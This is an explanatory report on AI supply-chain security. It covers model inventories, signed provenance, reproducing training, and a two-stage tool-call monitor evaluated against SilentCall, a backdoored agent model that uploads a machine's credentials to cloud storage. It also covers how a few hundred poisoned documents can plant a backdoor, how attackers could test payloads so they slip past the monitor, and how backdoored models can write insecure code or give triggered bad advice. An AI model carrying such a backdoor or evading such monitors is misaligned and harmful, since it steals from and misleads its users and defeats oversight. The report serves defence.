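A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a list of the components in a program. Companies use it mainly to find every product that contains a component they have learned is unsafe. Governments now want similar lists for AI. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance on what these lists should contain, including a hash of the model, the model it derives from, the training methods, and the hash and origin of each dataset. The working group says that an inventory alone is not enough to improve security.

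Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, count 48 fields in the G7 list and doubt that it can serve as a minimum, partly because some fields are open-ended. The two main inventory formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can already describe models and datasets, but Friedman and Leiserson call practical use "nascent" and find no broad agreement on what every inventory must include.

Most publishers on Hugging Face disclose much less than the G7 list covers. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the labels on 1,922,385 models and found that 29.6% listed a base model and 7.1% listed their training datasets. Popular models have more documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 99.6% of the 500 most downloaded models had a descriptive page, but that the quality of these pages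 was very uneven.

A publisher can also sign a statement about how it made the model. In CoSAI's general form, the signer claims that a particular process produced the model from particular inputs. CoSAI places these records at the highest of three maturity levels, above signatures on single models and chains of signatures that link a model to its predecessors. In September 2025, the software for the OpenSSF standard could sign models but did not yet support these records. Liu and Tsai describe a more recent draft standard that would record hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization tool, though it is an individual's proposal.

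A signed record is only the publisher's claim unless someone else can confirm it. Trusted hardware can help, because a processor with its own protected key can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. This makes it harder to lie about the process, but it doesn't make the inputs safe. A few hundred poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor, and the hash of a dataset containing them would be just as valid as the hash of a clean one. If someone later discovered the poison, the hash would help identify which models had used that dataset.

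### Repeating the training

The most direct way to check a training record would be to repeat the training it describes and see whether the same weights come out. This kind of check can work for ordinary software; Liu and Tsai note that independent rebuilds of more than 96% of Debian packages give identical files. SLSA recommends such rebuilds because an attacker who has corrupted one build system may not have corrupted another, in which case the results will differ.

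Training is much harder to repeat. Checking a large model by retraining it would take about as much compute as the original training, and the publisher would have to release all the data, its order, the random seed and details of the software and hardware. Fine-tuning takes less compute. Pallakonda and colleagues trained the first stage of the smaller SilentCall model in about 25 minutes on four GPUs, so a hub could repeat a job of that size if it had the data.

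Even with the same data and seed, retraining rarely reproduces the weights exactly, because computers round after each calculation and the order of the calculations affects the result. For example, a computer that keeps four significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds back to 1000 after each step. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. GPUs split long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order of addition can change with the hardware or software, or even from run to run. Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so small differences can grow.

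Liu and Tsai saw a mild form of this without any training. They tried to recompute one publisher's calibration data, which are statistics gathered by running a model on a fixed text. They used the same model, text and software version, but none of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.006%, yet quantizing with the recomputed values changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays.

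An auditor could instead check whether the repeated model behaves like the published one, but this is poor evidence about backdoors. Near SilentCall's threshold, runs that differed only in their random seeds had very different success rates, so a repeat could be much less dangerous than the published model. An exact match would be strong evidence that the training record was true, but the repeated model would also contain any backdoor that came from the recorded data, so the auditor would still have to look for poison in the data itself.

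### Watching the tool calls

A defender who can't confirm that a model is safe can check each action before it happens. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that does this for agents. It reads the tool calls an agent program is about to carry out, so it doesn't need access to the weights or knowledge of the trigger.

The monitor has two stages. A small classifier, trained on 11,671 labelled tool calls, first rates each call as safe, suspicious or critical in about 4 milliseconds. Critical calls then go to a second language model, the judge, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. For example, the user may have asked to delete a folder.

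Pallakonda and colleagues tested several versions on 10,007 tool calls from the conversations they had written to train the SilentCall models.

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
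| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The recommended version uses Qwen3.5-2B, which runs on the user's own machine. The smaller Qwen judge let through two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged, so a weak judge can make the monitor less safe than the classifier alone.

At a false-positive rate of 1.73%, an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls will cause

1,000 × 0.0173 ≈ 17

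false alarms. The classifier alone would cause about 164. Seventeen may sound tolerable, but agents often make many calls in a single task. If false alarms occur independently, a task with 40 calls has about a 50% chance of at least one. Users may not check them all carefully, since Pallakonda and colleagues describe how people who review every call at first switch to automatic approval once the agent has proved reliable.

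The delay should be shorter in normal use. The judge had to read 42.9% of the test calls, but the published rates imply that nearly a third of all test calls were malicious. With almost no malicious calls, the judge would read about one call in six.

The perfect detection rate is much weaker evidence than it looks, because every malicious call in the test carried the same payload. Pallakonda and colleagues showed that their monitor recognises one kind of theft in thousands of different conversations, and they treat other payloads as a separate question. The payload was also conspicuous, because few coding tasks require sending all of a machine's credentials to outside storage. Encouragingly, the classifier had not seen it in training. But a hostile publisher could test payloads against the monitor in advance, as attackers do with scanners of model files, and choose one that looked like part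 of the user's task. Pallakonda and colleagues cite an attack by Zhang and Pei that disguises theft as an ordinary request for information and that existing filters failed to stop.

A monitor that checks the final text of each tool call can catch calls added by a tampered tokenizer or prompted by a malicious chat template, as well as those that come from the weights. It can't catch malicious Python code in the model's folder, because that code can act on the computer without making a tool call.

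### Limiting what a model can reach

A defender can also keep sandbox-style limits in place while the model is in use. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs. Holmes recommends it for agents that run downloaded models, and advises restricting the tools they can use and the credentials stored in their environment.

This limits the harm in a case like SilentCall. If the agent's environment holds only a temporary key to one code repository, the attacker gets only that key. The same is true if the theft comes from a pickle file, a Python module or a tokenizer, as long as the limits apply to the whole process and not just the agent's tools.

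SilentCall uploads to a cloud storage service that many developers use for legitimate work, so a network rule that allowed the whole service would also allow the theft. A stricter rule would permit only the organisation's own storage account. Data could still leave through another permitted route, for example if the agent is allowed to send email or publish code.

How much these limits reduce a model's usefulness depends on the job. A model that summarises documents doesn't need network access or credentials, so removing them has almost no effect on its work. A coding agent without internet access can't install packages or read current documentation, so someone has to prepare these in advance. An assistant that can draft emails but not send them is much safer, but its owner has to read and send every message. Asking for approval only before irreversible actions is a reasonable compromise,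 though it also relies on the user paying attention.

Neither monitoring nor access limits can stop harm that comes through the work the model is supposed to do. When a backdoored model writes insecure code, as in *Sleeper Agents*, a monitor has no reason to block the action, because writing code is the model's job. The model would write the same code on an isolated machine, and the damage would begin when someone used the code elsewhere. For example, an attacker could use Mada's method to add a subtle flaw to every Linux kernel fix.

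Bad advice is even harder to contain, because the model needs no tools to give it. A model could recommend a particular supplier or understate a medical risk only when a certain topic came up, and the user would carry out the harmful action. The user would have to check the answer against an independent source, which uses up some of the time the model was meant to save.
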